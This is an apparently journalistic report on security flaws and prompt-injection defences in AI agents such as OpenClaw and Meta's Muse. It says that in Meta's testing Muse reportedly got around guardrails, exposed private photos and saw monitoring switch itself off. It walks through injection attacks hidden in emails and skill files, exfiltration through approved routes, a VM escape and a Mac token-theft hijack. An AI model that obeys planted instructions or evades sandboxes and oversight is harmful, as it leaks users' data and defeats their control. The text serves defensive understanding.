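Some users made their gateway reachable from outside, for instance to use it away from home. In January, O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed control pages. Many were behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them to another program. When the proxy runs on the same computer as the gateway and the user has set it up wrongly, the gateway treats the forwarded requests as local and doesn't require a login. Strangers could therefore see private data.

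Resecurity also found hundreds of installations open to the internet, many with weak logins or unsafe settings. In several cases an outsider could reach API keys, login tokens and private chats, or run commands on the computer. These installations belonged to real people, but a scan can't show whether anyone had already broken into them.

CyberInsider reports that the number of OpenClaw instances rose from 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of January, presumably counting those visible from the internet. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives two figures for May, over 65,000 from Shodan and over 180,000 from ZoomEye, which are both search engines for devices reachable from the internet. The nearly threefold difference suggests that at least one of them counts old addresses or things that aren't working gateways.

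An open gateway can still require a token or password, so none of these totals is the number of machines that anyone could take over. The totals matter most when someone finds a new flaw in the login, because attackers can use the same search engines to find targets. OpenClaw listens only on localhost by default, so most of these owners must have changed a setting or used a proxy, and a software update won't necessarily undo that.

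### Keys that malware can copy

An attacker who gets ordinary malware onto the computer doesn't need to connect to the gateway. OX Security warns that one infected machine could expose every connected account, because OpenClaw kept its keys in plain text. OX also found that credentials could remain in backup files after the user deleted them.

Password-stealing malware has collected browser logins for years. On a computer with OpenClaw, it may also find the keys for the user's chat apps, cloud services and language model in OpenClaw's folder. The malware in the fake skills was already looking for API keys, although ThaiCERT's list of what it stole doesn't specifically mention that folder. After such an infection, the keys and tokens to cancel include those that OpenClaw no longer shows.

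Encrypting the folder would stop the simplest thefts, but malware running under the user's login may still be able to decrypt the keys, because the gateway has to read them while the user is away. ThaiCERT lists the contents of Keychain, which is encrypted, among the things stolen.

### What the maintainers answered

In the same post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger says that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. The team published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. Steinberger complains that many reports merely pointed out that the agent can run commands, which it is designed to do.

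The rate of invalid reports supports his complaint. But 535 published reports in 111 days is almost five a day, and a user who updated once a month would have missed many fixes. The total is high partly because OpenClaw was famous and researchers examined it unusually closely, some using AI to search for bugs. AISLE's automated system alone found 15 of the flaws. A less popular agent with fewer reports isn't necessarily safer.

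Steinberger says that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent with untrusted people also shares its access. His view implies that most of the hardening dealt with threats ordinary users never face. That is fair for the pairing flaws, but the two website attacks worked against a single user at home. Even an agent with one trusted user reads emails and web pages that other people wrote.

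He also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and reported serious failures. He says the researchers switched off OpenClaw's guardrails and sandboxing, then presented the results as what users get by default. His objection about the guardrails is fair, but ordinary users don't get a sandbox by default.

OpenClaw moved functions out of its core into plugins, so users don't have to run code for functions they don't need. A second person now works on releases, which Steinberger used to make alone, and automatic tests run on every proposed change. The team also began to replace passwords and keys with references, to keep the secrets out of prompts and logs. Some of these measures took features away from ordinary users.

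The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) in February that such fixes can't remove the basic tension that more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous.

### OpenClaw in late 2026

OpenClaw 2.0 appeared at the end of August. TechSpot reports that it asks for credentials in a masked form that keeps them out of the chat and away from the model. It can also fetch them through 1Password, shows where a plugin comes from before the user installs it, and cancels a one-time approval if the automation's behaviour changes. The sandbox is still off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register, adds that the new secrets store isn't encrypted on disk. Hiding a key from the model helps against prompt injection, but malware can still copy it from the disk.

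In September the project published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, the firm that had earlier tested agentic browsers. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), also machine-written, reports that the audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high-severity and none critical, and that the maintainers fixed every one that needed action. The audit ran under an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI employs Steinberger and supports the project. Some of the findings resemble the spring's pairing flaws. For example, permissions got lost when a request passed through several steps, and a task already running could continue after the user withdrew its access.

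On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's Slack plugin, which didn't check whether a request was authorised. The flaw affects only people who use the plugin, which is an advantage of moving functions out of the core. Those users have to notice the warning and install another update.

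## Defences in the model and limits around it, 2025 to 2026

OpenClaw's maintainers could fix each vulnerability in the gateway by correcting its code, but prompt injection has no known equivalent fix. Developers therefore train models to ignore instructions in outside text and add filters that look for such instructions. They also restrict what the agent can do, to limit the damage when the model follows those instructions anyway.

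### Training, classifiers and automated attackers

Anthropic trains Claude against injections with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company puts malicious instructions into simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying and refusing them. This training protects every product that uses the model, but how well it works against a new kind of attack depends on how closely that attack resembles the ones in training.

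Many products add classifiers, which are models trained to label text as, for example, safe or suspicious. Anthropic runs classifiers it calls probes on the results of tool calls, such as the text of an email, before Claude acts on them. Some of its products also offer "auto mode", which adds a second classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. Classifiers sometimes misjudge ordinary text. An airline's email asking a customer to confirm a booking by Friday contains an instruction, as an attack does, and a filter strict enough to catch every disguised attack would also hold back a lot of genuine mail.

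Developers also attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Much of this is now automated. A program writes an attack, runs it against the agent, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July, describes one such tool, Shade, from the security firm Gray Swan.

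### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Attackers can use the same loop. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried it on twelve defences that others had developed. They tested ten against prompt injections and two against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In their designers' tests, most of the twelve defences had let almost no attacks through. But those tests used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic attack programs that weren't tailored to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, and none withstood the attacks.

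Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents carry out tasks with tools while injections try to divert them:

- Two defences only change the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them, but more than 95% of the adaptive attacks did.
- Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from 2% to 96%.
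- Of four classifiers, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. It failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a selected set of cases, they collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

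Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Against the classifiers, the attacking program also received a confidence score after each try, which a stranger writing to Anna would never see. The results therefore don't mean that a stranger's email had a 90% chance of succeeding against a protected agent in 2025, and the researchers still think classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

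### Success rates in 2026

Newer models resist injections much better than older ones, at least in the tests their developers publish. The widest comparison comes from a benchmark Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. In public competitions, people wrote injections meant to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. Gray Swan selected the attacks that worked across several models and ran them against others.

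Anthropic published results in July and again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Test | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| July: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| July | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
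| September: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| September | Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 9.2% |

Opus 5's results look worse in September than in July only because the test changed, so rates from the two months aren't comparable. In July, attackers succeeded on a single attempt 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, they succeeded on a single attempt 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1.

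Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection. The other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have included extra protection. In September, Anthropic left on its general safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, which passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to the older Opus 4.8. This made little difference to the results, because attacks succeeded at similarly low rates on both models.

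The figures for OpenAI's and Meta's models come from a competitor that leads the table, so they deserve some caution. But the differences are large. Most of the non-Claude models in the September test failed between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of task. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases where it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% where it used other tools. Reading mail through a connector is closest to using other tools. An agent that clicks through websites is closer to operating a computer through the screen, so it is probably easier to hijack, even with the same model.

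If attempts on the same task were independent, a 3.1% chance per attempt would give an attacker about a 38% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. The successes must therefore cluster in certain scenarios, while almost all attempts fail in others. The average doesn't show users which kind of scenario their own setup resembles.

#### Tests with adaptive attackers

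Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so the criticism by Nasr and colleagues applies to it too. The attacks had worked on other models, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models typically do worse on this benchmark if competitors attacked them directly while the set was being collected, and Anthropic leaves such models out of its comparison.

In its July report, Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* and adds tests with attackers who adapt. Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes switched on, the rate fell to 0.18% and the number of scenarios to four. Against Opus 4.8 in the same mode, Shade succeeded in 23 scenarios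 without probes and 15 with them.

Anthropic also used Shade to attack agents that operate a computer through the screen. Opus 5 failed in one of 14 scenarios, with or without the probes.

Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up the agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is weaker for a consumer product than for a company's internal agent because an attacker can practise on their own account first, as Zenity pointed out about Comet. The coding test was too easy for Opus 5 in one respect, because Shade had prepared its attacks using earlier models.

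The best result is for browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios when auto mode was on. Without the extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, although Opus 5 has the better overall record.

The headline overstates the result. Even if real attacks resembled the test scenarios, no failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only when a product has auto mode and the user has turned it on.

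Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test. However, the summary warns that Opus 5.5 is, in one respect, more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

### The argument over layers

Anthropic argues for combining defences because the probes check what goes into the model and auto mode's second classifier checks what comes out, so an attacker has to get past both. If each check missed 2% of attacks and the misses were independent, 0.04% would get past both. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said the test results excited him more than its other scores (quoted in Willison, 2026).

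But the misses may not be independent. An attacker can look for a message that gets past both checks at once, and Nasr and colleagues found such messages even when they combined several classifiers. Many of the successful messages looked like routine company policy, which can mislead the model while containing little that a classifier would flag.

The benefit of a second layer varied widely in Anthropic's own tests. In the coding test, the probes stopped about two thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through the screen with extended thinking, the probes reduced the success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

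Both sides agree that filters reduce the number of successful attacks but disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A user who receives one malicious email a year might reasonably accept a failure rate of one in a thousand, but at that rate an attacker who sends a million emails would get into about a thousand inboxes.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) favours hard boundaries enforced by code, and criticises some people at Anthropic and OpenAI for still saying that prompt injection could be fixed. This seems a little unfair to OpenAI, which conceded in December that it might never fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder. The companies also use hard boundaries. For example, OpenAI's Atlas browser would not click Amazon's purchase button, however researchers worded their instructions.

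### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, is a rule for deciding where to put such boundaries. Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
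- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also includes actions that send no data out, such as placing orders. Atlas's Amazon purchase would fall under the rule even if no private data had leaked, because Atlas read a stranger's page, had access to the user's account and could change the order.

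Meta's own example is an email assistant, and the same choices apply to Anna's agent. She could give up any one of the three properties:

- Without A, the agent reads only mail from people she trusts. The stranger's delivery notice never reaches the model.
- Without B, the agent has no access to her real mailbox. That makes it safe but useless for this job.
- Without C, the agent can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after she has checked the draft.

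Removing A gives only limited protection, because attackers can take over a trusted sender's account. Radware's worm could spread this way if hijacked agents sent the messages themselves. Removing C is probably the best choice for Anna, since she mostly wants the agent to read and draft. The restriction also has to cover every way the agent can act on outside systems or send data to them. Meta's hypothetical travel agent, for example, asks the user to confirm each booking or payment, and it doesn't open web addresses it has constructed itself, which is the kind ShadowLeak used.

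The per-session limit is harder to apply to an agent with memory. ZombieAgent planted a rule in one conversation that ChatGPT followed in later ones. An agent that loads old notes may therefore begin a session with a stranger's text already loaded, so developers would have to count the agent as having property A from the start. Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before gaining that access.

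Meta lists spam, hallucinations, excessive permissions and misinformation in the agent's answers among the problems that remain under the rule. Many people want a personal agent to work in the background, but Meta admits that the rule won't fit some popular uses of this kind, because asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

### Boundaries that are too coarse

A boundary also fails if an attacker can use a route it permits. Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran in a sandbox that let it contact only approved internet addresses. VentureBeat reports that the security firm PromptArmor put a file disguised as a skill into a folder that the user had shared with Cowork. Hidden instructions in the file made Claude send private data through Anthropic's API, which was on the approved list. The demonstration worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most capable model.

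*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about email. If a sandbox lets the agent send mail, an injected instruction can make it leak sensitive data in a plausible message. The sandbox controls whether the agent may send mail, but not where the contents or the recipient's address came from.

### One email task through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks where data came from. It uses the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans the task without seeing any untrusted data and another reads the data but cannot act.

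Suppose Anna asks her agent to find the invoice number in the plumber's latest email and send it to her husband. An attacker has broken into the plumber's account and hidden a request for Anna's password-reset messages in that email.

1. The planning model receives Anna's request and a description of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the email, extracts the invoice number, looks up Tom's address in Anna's contacts and sends him the number.
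2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as coming from the plumber.
3. A second model reads the email and returns what should be the invoice number. This model has no tools, so the hidden request can't make it search the mailbox or send anything.
4. The interpreter labels the number as derived from the plumber's email. It labels Tom's address as coming from Anna's contacts.
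5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. The policy might say that the recipient must come from Anna's request or her contacts, and that information from the plumber may go to Tom. Both conditions hold, so the interpreter sends the message.

The attack fails because no line of the program searches for password-reset messages. The plan was complete before either model saw the email, whereas in the original attack on Anna a single model read the stranger's text and then chose the next tool call. CaMeL keeps Anna's authority separate from the stranger's text, much as Hardy wanted the compiler to keep its two sources of authority separate.

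The hidden text in the plumber's email might still make the second model return a false invoice number, which Tom would then receive. If Anna had asked the agent to pay the plumber using the bank details in his email, the program could run as planned and pay the attacker. A policy could block payments to any account number taken from an email, but Anna would then have to confirm each new payee herself.

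#### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL has the most trouble with tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. If Anna says "do whatever Tom asks in his last email", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email. The agent must either refuse or let the email influence the plan, which removes much of the protection. Someone also has to write policies that are strict enough to stop attacks but still allow legitimate work.

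*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that in AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences, with a "comparatively modest" loss in its ability to complete tasks. Two of the three were the prompt-changing defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke, so beating them on a benchmark is weak evidence that CaMeL is secure. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the twelve defences they tested.

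That argument assumes that the interpreter works correctly, though ensuring this is at least a conventional software problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python, even in restricted form, because some of its features make it hard to determine in advance where a program's data may go. It recommends a simpler language built for the purpose, with limited loops and plain conditions.

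*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, from October 2026, deals with systems of several cooperating agents. An attacker might plant an injection in a database that one agent reads, and that agent can then pass it to another in a message. The Atlas purchase had the same structure, with Rufus as the second agent. Labels like CaMeL's would have helped only if Atlas had passed them on and Amazon had trusted them.

### Asking the user

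When a strict boundary would make an agent useless, designers usually require the user's approval instead. Code outside the model holds back an action until the user agrees, so a hijacked model can request the action but can't complete it alone.

How much an approval prompt protects the user depends on what it shows. Link's approval request, for example, leaves out the delivery address and relies on the agent's own description of the purchase. Zenity's researchers got into a Google Drive after the user approved a reasonable-looking plan. A prompt is more useful if it shows the actual recipient, amount or address, taken directly from the pending action. It also has to appear somewhere the agent can't click, and the software should check that clicks really come from the user. Constantin reports that in July 2026 Manifold Security showed how another browser extension could forge the click that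 starts one of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks, making Claude read the user's Gmail. This happened silently if the user had already switched on the mode that lets Claude act without asking.

Users also get tired of being asked for approval. Suppose an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in a year is malicious. The user would have to find one bad request among 14,600, which would take about 20 hours at five seconds each. Most people would start approving requests without reading them long before then. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its Rule of Two can fail.

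In a post about Cowork that VentureBeat quotes, Willison wrote that it isn't fair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to look out for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. Anna would see only that her agent was trying to open a file or a website, which it does all day.

Fewer approval prompts would help if they still covered the actions that matter. An agent could read a calendar without asking, but always ask before sending money to a new payee. However, a series of harmless-looking steps can still result in theft. In ShadowLeak, the agent only searched an inbox and opened a web page, and a user who had asked for research would probably have allowed both.

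Developers are also having other models approve some of an agent's actions. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and Meta is researching agents that would supervise other agents. An automatic supervisor can check every action without getting tired. But if it reads text that an attacker wrote, the attacker can try to fool it too.

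## Muse's launch design and the Mac app flaw, September 2026

Meta's Muse combines most of these defences in one consumer product. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, explained the design in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, published on launch day, 8 September 2026. Sheasha (2026) writes that Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, but that any such agent will still make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads. Meta therefore assumed that the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage.

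Less than two weeks later, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware on a Mac could take control of Muse without breaking through any of these limits. The malware captured the user's login from Muse's new Mac app, which let an attacker give Muse orders as the user.

### One virtual machine per user

Each user gets a virtual machine on Meta's servers. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system, and one physical machine can run many of them. Muse works and browses in the user's virtual machine, and stores the user's data and credentials for connected services there. The phone app only relays messages, so Muse can continue a task after the user closes the app.

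Separate machines should keep one user's agent away from another user's data, which matters because Muse writes and runs code and anyone, including an attacker, can open an account. The separation also protects the user's own devices. A malicious command in OpenClaw runs on the computer where the user keeps tax returns and passport scans. In Muse, it runs on a machine that holds only what the user has put into Muse or connected to it, though for many users that includes a whole mailbox.

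As with ShadowLeak, antivirus software on a laptop can't detect an attack on the vendor's servers. The user has to rely on Muse's audit trail, which lists what the agent has done and plans to do.

The virtual machine gives less protection against Meta itself, because whoever runs the physical computer can normally read the memory and disk of the virtual machines on it. *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article, reports that company policy, not encryption, restricts employees' access to user data. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta can also use the queries people send to its models unless they opt out. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems.

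Meta plans to release a Confidential VM later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, to design it. The company has promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but the newsletter found no timetable for either. The encryption would help against a snooping employee or an intruder in Meta's data centre, but not against prompt injection, because Muse has to read the user's mail unencrypted to use it.

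### The agent's cell

Within each virtual machine, Meta keeps the agent's program, the user's files and every tool the agent runs in a container it calls the runtime cell. The security services run outside the cell. Sheasha describes the result as "two isolated security domains on one box".

Suppose a malicious file gets Muse to run a harmful program. The program may even become root, the administrator account that can normally do anything on a Linux computer. But root inside the cell counts as an ordinary user without privileges outside it. Meta has also taken away several abilities that the program could use to attack the guards:

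- Programs in the cell lack the special privilege to inspect other users' running programs, which an attacker could use to read secrets from memory.
- They can't reconfigure the machine's network, which might let them send data out by an unguarded route.
- They can't use io_uring, a fast way to ask the operating system's kernel to read and write data. Researchers have found many security bugs in it.

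A container shares a kernel with the virtual machine it runs in, so an attacker who exploited a suitable kernel bug could escape the container and perhaps reach the user's stored credentials. The virtual machine would still protect other users.

OpenClaw's sandbox had a simpler weakness, since it was off by default and anyone with the administrator token could turn it off after it was enabled. Muse's cell is built into the product, and a program running inside the cell shouldn't be able to remove it.

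Meta also runs separate models and classifiers outside the cell to check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for prompt injection, among other things. A hijacked agent can't easily switch them off, but running outside the cell doesn't make them better at recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues got past similar classifiers by adapting their attacks. Muse runs on Meta's Muse Spark model, which failed more often than Anthropic's models in tests Anthropic published in July. Meta may have improved the model since then, and its classifiers should stop some attacks, but the result shows why Meta didn't want to depend on the model alone.

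### Stand-ins for passwords and tokens

When a user connects a service, Muse puts the real password or token in a credential store outside the cell. The agent gets a surrogate, a stand-in that is useless anywhere else. Suppose Anna, from the earlier invented case, asks Muse what she is doing on Friday:

1. The agent writes a request to her calendar service, with the surrogate where the token should be.
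2. The request leaves the cell, and Sentinel, a separate program that controls all outgoing traffic, checks whether to allow it.
3. At the network boundary, Sentinel swaps the real token in and the request goes out.
4. The calendar service accepts the token and returns her appointments, which go back to the agent.

This should prevent an attacker from capturing the token through prompt injection. If a stranger's email causes Muse to reveal all the information it has about Anna's calendar login, the stranger gets only the surrogate, which the calendar service would reject. A malicious program in the cell would also get only the surrogate. In OpenClaw, the same program could have read the keys from a folder. Stripe's single-use card numbers serve a similar purpose for purchases.

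A hijacked agent could still misuse the token without seeing it. If Anna has allowed the agent to read her mail, it is not obvious why Sentinel would block a request to the mail service for her messages. The credential store also protects only the secrets that users give it as credentials. A mail connector handles a password-reset link or login code in Anna's inbox as ordinary text, and such links or codes were all Zenity's researchers needed to take over Slack, X and Claude accounts.

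Website passwords are harder to hide from Muse than connector tokens. Meta says Muse can't see passwords even when the user types them into Muse's browser. The protection also has to cover session cookies, which give access to an account without the password.

Meta also plans to let Muse use logins that people keep in 1Password. Researchers got Comet to open the vault's web page and reveal a saved password. The same attack could work on Muse if its browser could open an unlocked vault. It would be safer for 1Password to pass each login straight to the credential store.

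### What Sentinel can stop

When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whatever leaves the virtual machine against existing authorisation policies. Sheasha says the agent can't override Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine but outside the cell.

The main purpose is to stop data leaks and unwanted actions after an injection succeeds. In Anna's case, the model's last harmful step was sending her password-reset messages to a stranger. Muse lets users choose whether it can only read their email or also send messages. If Anna gave Muse read-only access, Sentinel should block the message. If she also allowed sending, Muse should ask her first, since Meta says it checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

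Muse has all three properties in Meta's own Rule of Two, so under that rule it must not act without supervision. The user supervises its emails and purchases, and Sentinel does most of the supervising for the rest of its traffic.

Web browsing is difficult to secure because an agent can leak data just by opening a page, as it did with a name and an address in ShadowLeak. An agent that does research has to open pages its user has never heard of, and few users would put up with a question about each one. Sentinel therefore has to let many requests through automatically, and its usefulness depends on how well its policies distinguish normal requests from ones that carry stolen data. Even close inspection of each request might miss a leak, since ZombieAgent could send information by choosing which unaltered URLs to open.

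The same problem affects purchases. Atlas bought a tablet on Amazon by writing a message to Amazon's shopping assistant. Sentinel would have to recognise that a line of chat was an order before it could ask the user about it. (Amazon has blocked Muse, but other shops have assistants too.)

Muse can also write its own connectors for services that Meta doesn't support. Meta worked with the service providers on the initial connectors, but nobody at Meta has reviewed a connector that Muse has just written, and Muse may have written it after reading instructions on an untrusted website. The connector's requests still have to pass Sentinel. The policies for such connectors are especially important because a general permission to contact the service would allow harmful requests as well as useful ones.

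The launch post calls Sentinel an agent, while in other descriptions it applies policies. If a language model makes some of its decisions, an attacker can try to mislead that model too. That wouldn't work against a fixed rule, such as one that bars a user's agent from sending email.

#### Signs of trouble before launch

Sheasha admits that letting Muse run an inbox unattended "didn't always work out as planned" during Meta's own testing. *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* cites a Reuters report on employees who were testing Muse as late as launch week. One was pleased with how it handled a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Others said it got around guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos, and that monitoring turned itself off without explanation. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Reuters that mistakes were bound to happen but that safety, security and privacy had guided the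 whole design.

No attacker was involved in these failures, and the newsletter's short account doesn't make clear which guardrail failed. The incident is weak evidence about Sentinel if the guardrail was only an instruction to the model. It would be much more serious if an action got past Sentinel, because an attacker could presumably cause the same failure deliberately.

Meta opened its private bug bounty programme to everyone at launch. It offers up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. By comparison, Google paid Zenity $1,000 for its findings about Gemini in Chrome. Meta also says in advance that a prompt injection can be a flaw worth paying for, whereas Anthropic had closed Zenity's first report on Claude in Chrome as merely informative.

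### A way out of the virtual machine

404 Media reported that, shortly before launch, Meta rushed to fix a flaw in its outermost security boundary, a "VM escape" vulnerability that could have let a Muse user access sensitive internal Meta databases.

A virtual machine escape lets a program inside a virtual machine reach the systems outside it. Most attacks described so far begin with a stranger who has to trick someone's agent. A Muse customer could attempt an escape without tricking anyone, because Muse gives each customer a virtual machine that runs code on request.

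404 Media describes a danger to Meta's own data. An escape could also threaten other users if the attacker could get from Meta's internal systems into their virtual machines, though 404 Media doesn't claim this in its summary. It describes what the flaw could have allowed and reports no theft. Meta fixed the flaw before launch, so the public was probably never exposed to it.

The flaw weakens the launch post's claim that Meta keeps each user's computer "contained so no one else's agent can reach it". That containment depends on software that Meta was still hurriedly fixing shortly before the public launch. However, a private bounty programme exists partly to find such flaws before launch.

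### The Mac app

At launch, Muse was available through iPhone and Android apps, a website and WhatsApp. Meta added a Mac app on 17 September, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026), though Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor* gives 18 September. With the user's permission, the Mac app can read local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar, and access the microphone, camera and location. It keeps running after the user closes its window.

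The Mac app gave attackers more to gain, because Muse could now reach data on the user's own computer as well as in the cloud. It also gave them a possible new route of attack through other software installed on that computer. Programs running under the same user account on a Mac can often read and change each other's settings, whereas phones isolate apps quite strictly.

Wardle, who founded the Objective-See Foundation and previously worked for NASA and the US National Security Agency, disclosed the flaw on 21 September. Meta had left several undocumented settings in the app. Many were harmless, such as one that turned on dark mode, but another controlled which server transcribed the user's speech.

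The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker gets a program or command to run under the user's account on the Mac. It needs no special macOS permissions.
2. The program changes the dictation setting so that it points to the attacker's server.
3. The user dictates a request to Muse. The app sends the recording to the attacker's server, and the attacker obtains the token that the app uses to log in to the user's Muse account.
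4. The attacker uses the token to give Muse orders.

OpenClaw had much the same flaw in January, when its control page sent the gateway token to whatever address a link contained. In both products, a program sent its most valuable secret to a server without checking that the server belonged to the right party.

According to Punto Informatico, Wardle identified two design errors: Meta let other programs change the hidden settings, and it sent dictation to the cloud. He considered the second error worse because recent Macs can turn speech into text themselves, so the app could have avoided sending recordings to a transcription server.

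The token's permissions were arguably a third error. A transcription server has to verify that a request comes from a Muse user, but that doesn't require a token that can control the whole agent. If Meta had issued a separate token for dictation, a thief could have done little with it except transcribe speech.

Punto Informatico says the attacker could also use the flaw for prompt injection. The article doesn't explain how, but a transcription server returns the user's spoken words as text, so a malicious one could presumably return different words. Muse would then receive the attacker's instruction as the user's own request. Training a model not to follow instructions in emails and web pages wouldn't help, because the model is supposed to follow its user's requests.

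#### What Wardle demonstrated

Starting from a Mac, Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to get the location of an iPhone in Barcelona and make the phone scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. Malware on a Mac normally cannot get an iPhone's location, but this phone's owner had linked it to Muse.

Digital Trends' *Meta's Muse AI agent is a big hit* reports further demonstrations that used Muse's permissions to write files and take photos. macOS normally asks the user for permission before a program can use the camera. The attacker's program could take photos without triggering this prompt because the user had already given Muse camera access. In Hardy's terms, this made Muse a confused deputy.

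Wardle called Muse "the ultimate backdoor" and published working code on GitHub. These were a researcher's demonstrations, and Columbus reports no attack on a real user.

### Why the cloud protections did not help

Columbus notes that the flaw didn't defeat the protections in Meta's cloud. The virtual machine, the cell, the credential store and Sentinel all apparently worked as Meta intended. They guard against a hijacked agent or a malicious program in the cell, but this attacker had the user's token, so they treated the attacker as the user.

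If someone had captured Anna's Muse token this way, they could have asked Muse to look through her mail. Muse would have written the request, Sentinel would have found that Anna had allowed Muse to read mail, and her Gmail token would have gone out with the request as usual. The attacker would not have needed to see the Gmail token, which the credential store hides from the agent and from anyone who talks to the agent.

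Approval requests might not have helped either. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, but it asks through the account that the attacker now controls. If the attacker could answer these requests, they would not protect the user. It is unclear from the reports on Wardle's work whether he tried this. Meta could reduce the risk by sending important requests only to a device the user has already confirmed, or by requiring a fingerprint, as Link does for payments.

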